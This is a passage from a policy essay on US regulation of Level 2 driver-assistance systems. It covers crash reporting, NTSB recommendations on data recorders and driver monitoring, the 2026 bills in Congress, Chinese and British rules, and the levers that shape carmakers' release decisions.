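NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why the agency kept the order in this form. The agency received fourteen comments, one of which asked it to stop requiring Level 2 reports. It refused because those reports had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses, which would have added to the companies' work. It estimates that compliance now takes 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs across the industry. That seems a modest amount of work for the main federal source of information on these crashes. The order was issued in April 2025 and expires after three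 years, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

The larger problem is that the five-day reporting deadline runs only from when the company learns of a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. Its cars did not transmit airbag deployments to the company. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports and Tesla filed 2,439. Nine makers filed fewer than ten each, according to the NTSB, although more than half of the 2023 model-year cars from nine large makers could centre themselves in a lane.

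This gives companies a poor incentive, because a maker can comply fully while knowing very little, and automatic reporting has made Tesla's record look worse. The reports have also varied in quality, and NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving and vice versa.

### Nine years of asking for data

Even a prompt report is of limited use if the car did not record what the autopilot was doing. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand such crashes. It also asked NHTSA to require new cars to record those data, and companies to report crashes and miles driven with automation on. In 2020, the NTSB judged the response to all three recommendations unacceptable.

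In December 2024, NHTSA extended its requirements for crash recorders. They must now store data from the 20 seconds before a crash instead of 5, and take ten readings a second instead of two. They do not have to record whether an autopilot was on. The department's agenda for autumn 2024 included a first step towards requiring this, but NHTSA dropped it in 2025. The law does not require carmakers to fit a recorder, although almost every new car has one.

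This gap hindered the Ford investigations. The BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car failed to record the crash, and the one in the Philadelphia car was set to keep only two seconds of pre-crash data. To read the driver-monitoring data, investigators needed Ford's help, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither the police nor its own staff could have established that BlueCruise was on.

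In April 2026 the agency closed its 2017 recommendations as failures and replaced them. Its letters, NTSB (2026), ask NHTSA to require three things of every new car with Level 2:

- an automatic message to the maker after a reportable crash;
- a record of whether the system was available, when it refused to start, what alerts it gave and which parts had faults;
- driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and warns the driver early.

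A fourth recommendation is that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines on Level 2 design, including a maximum speed that suits the whole car's capabilities. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph, far above the speeds at which emergency braking is likely to help. The department has issued four versions of its automated vehicle policy since 2016, all covering only Level 3 and above.

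These requests are sensible, but the NTSB can only recommend them. The new list also omits the miles driven with automation on, which the old list included and which would still be needed to calculate a crash rate from better crash reports.

### Bills that did not pass

Congress considered three relevant bills in 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for automated driving systems and a national store of crash and mileage data, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February, after Democrat Debbie Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) defines automated driving systems as Level 3 and above, which leaves out supervised systems. Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, called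 this omission the "Level 2 Loophole" in testimony to the committee.

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act does cover Level 2, but mostly by addressing what the public is told about it. The bill would set up a working group on explaining to the public how partial automation differs from automated driving, with a report due within three years of the group's creation (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389*, 2026). Consumer Reports (2026) welcomed the bill's provisions on misleading claims about automation. The committee approved the bill 48 to 1 (Fleet Maintenance, *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*, 2026), which suggests that informing drivers is politically much easier than regulating the systems they use.

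The third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers lorries and other commercial vehicles. It would give the department two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, through a safety case, that their vehicles are at least as safe as those with a human driver. An advisory committee of industry, labour and safety representatives would advise on how many vehicles one remote worker may safely look after. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the 62 to 2 vote in May, which was a committee vote despite the paper's title.

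The BUILD America 250 Act never reached a vote of the full House, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicted that Congress would extend the existing highway law instead. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the House transport committee, has said the committee will not start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). The article also reports critics' fears that the bill would speed up the release of untested automated vehicles.

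Passing a law would not guarantee these safeguards either. Congress has already ordered NHTSA to require technology that detects impaired drivers, such as the alcohol-impaired driver in the Philadelphia crash, but the agency missed the statutory deadline.

### Why American regulators avoid detailed rules

One reason is that a federal safety standard must by law be practicable and objective, so NHTSA needs a test that gives the same result each time. Such a test is harder to design for a driver's attention than for a brake. The agency has been researching tests for driver monitoring. In July 2025 it told the NTSB that SAE International had shown no interest in helping to write a standard, and that NHTSA had enough expertise to write one alone.

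The government also sees rules as a burden on a young industry. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation promised in its April 2025 framework to "unleash innovation by removing unnecessary regulatory barriers". The department's current work on standards fits that aim. In May 2026, NHTSA sent the White House a proposal to adapt the brake standard to vehicles with automated driving systems, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

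Carmakers support some federal rules but resist those they consider unworkable. Tesla and Honda both called for a single national framework in February 2026, according to Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. That would spare them from meeting different requirements in each state. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the emergency braking standard in court, arguing that current technology could not reliably meet it.

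Detailed rules can preserve an inferior design, which is the best argument against them. If NHTSA had written a standard in 2015, it might well have required a torque sensor in the steering wheel, and makers would have had less reason to develop cameras. A rule can avoid this problem by specifying a result instead of a part. For example, the NTSB's request for warnings about repeated short glances does not mention a camera, so any sensor that worked would satisfy it. Europe already requires distraction warnings in every new car, so it is hard to argue that no practicable test exists, though NHTSA may reasonably want a stricter one.

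### China and Britain

China requires government approval before sale, and a February 2025 notice extended its control to software updates after sale. A maker must file an update with the industry ministry before sending it out. An update that changes approved technical features may need new approval. If an update repairs a safety defect, the maker must treat it as a recall. The recall rule addresses a problem NHTSA had with Tesla's 2023 recall, which left out updates that seemed related.

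The mandatory Level 2 standard that the ministry drafted in September 2025 covers systems that stay in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. They would have to detect hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, issue stronger warnings if the driver did not respond, and temporarily lock out drivers who kept ignoring the warnings. Makers would have to pass tests on tracks and public roads. As written, the draft is close to Regulation 171, though its road testing may be stricter. Its effect on crashes is not yet known, because it would not apply to new vehicle types until January 2027.

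Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on systems that drive themselves. The government must authorise each such vehicle, which must drive to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while the system is on. This removes the moral crumple zone, at least in criminal law, because the company can no longer blame a driver for not watching. The person must still respond to a takeover request.

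The Act also makes it an offence to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold it. If Cruise had briefed British officials in the same way under this law, leaving out the dragging could have been a crime even if the car's design was lawful. For Level 2, the Act mainly bans marketing that could lead people to think a car drives itself when it doesn't. Most of the Act still needed detailed regulations in 2026, so its effects can only be predicted.

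### What changes a company's decision before release

The evidence is clearest for approval rules, which changed what customers could buy in two cases. Volkswagen and Porsche withdrew cars from the European market because the cars did not meet the security rules. Tesla sells a version of Full Self-Driving in Europe that requires the driver to stay attentive, while Musk has said that the American version would allow some texting. It is less clear how many lives approval saves, since nobody seems to have compared Level 2 crashes in Europe and America in a way that isolates its effect.

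Safety ratings can change vehicle designs even though they have no legal force. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Most of the first cars did badly, and makers strengthened many models within a few years. When the institute later tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well, only one protected the passenger equally well, because makers had improved what the original test measured. Similarly, a company might tune its driver-monitoring timer to the exact sequence of glances in a test. There is still little evidence of how ratings affect autopilots, because the institute's first ratings of them date only from March 2024.

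The threat of a lawsuit should matter before release, but any damages may be years away. The Benavides jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a $243 million bill due in 6.3 years at about $133 million today, then multiply that by the small chance of losing such a case. The threat may be growing in Europe, where a new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and can make a company liable for failing to supply a safety update. Courts may also presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. These rules could plausibly make companies more careful, but no case has tested this.

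Recalls clearly change cars already on the road, as the 98.8% completion rate for Tesla's 2023 recall shows. Their effect on the next launch is harder to detect and has probably weakened now that companies can fix cars cheaply with over-the-air software updates.

The remaining tool is the company's own release gate, a written list of conditions that a feature must meet before it ships. It works only if somebody can refuse to sign. ISO 26262 contains a version of this. At level D, the person who assesses the design's safety must be independent of the department that developed it in management, budget and release authority. The assumption about an attentive driver matters here too, because a hazard rated B needs a much less independent assessor than one rated D.

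Uber created an independent safety department after the Tempe crash, which suggests the company thought independent oversight had been missing, but does not show that the department would have prevented the crash. At Cruise, two executives kept the fleet running after safety staff had raised the question of grounding it, so a safety officer who can only advise may change little. An officer who reports to the board and can block a release would have a better chance of making a difference, though no study appears to have compared companies with and without one.

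A gate of this kind also creates records. If the chief executive overrules the safety officer, the company has a dated document showing that it knew of the safeguard and went ahead without it. That document would be very useful to an investigator or a jury, and the company's lawyers may advise against creating it for that reason. Regulators could make the record a condition of approval, perhaps eventually through safety management audits under UN Regulation 185.
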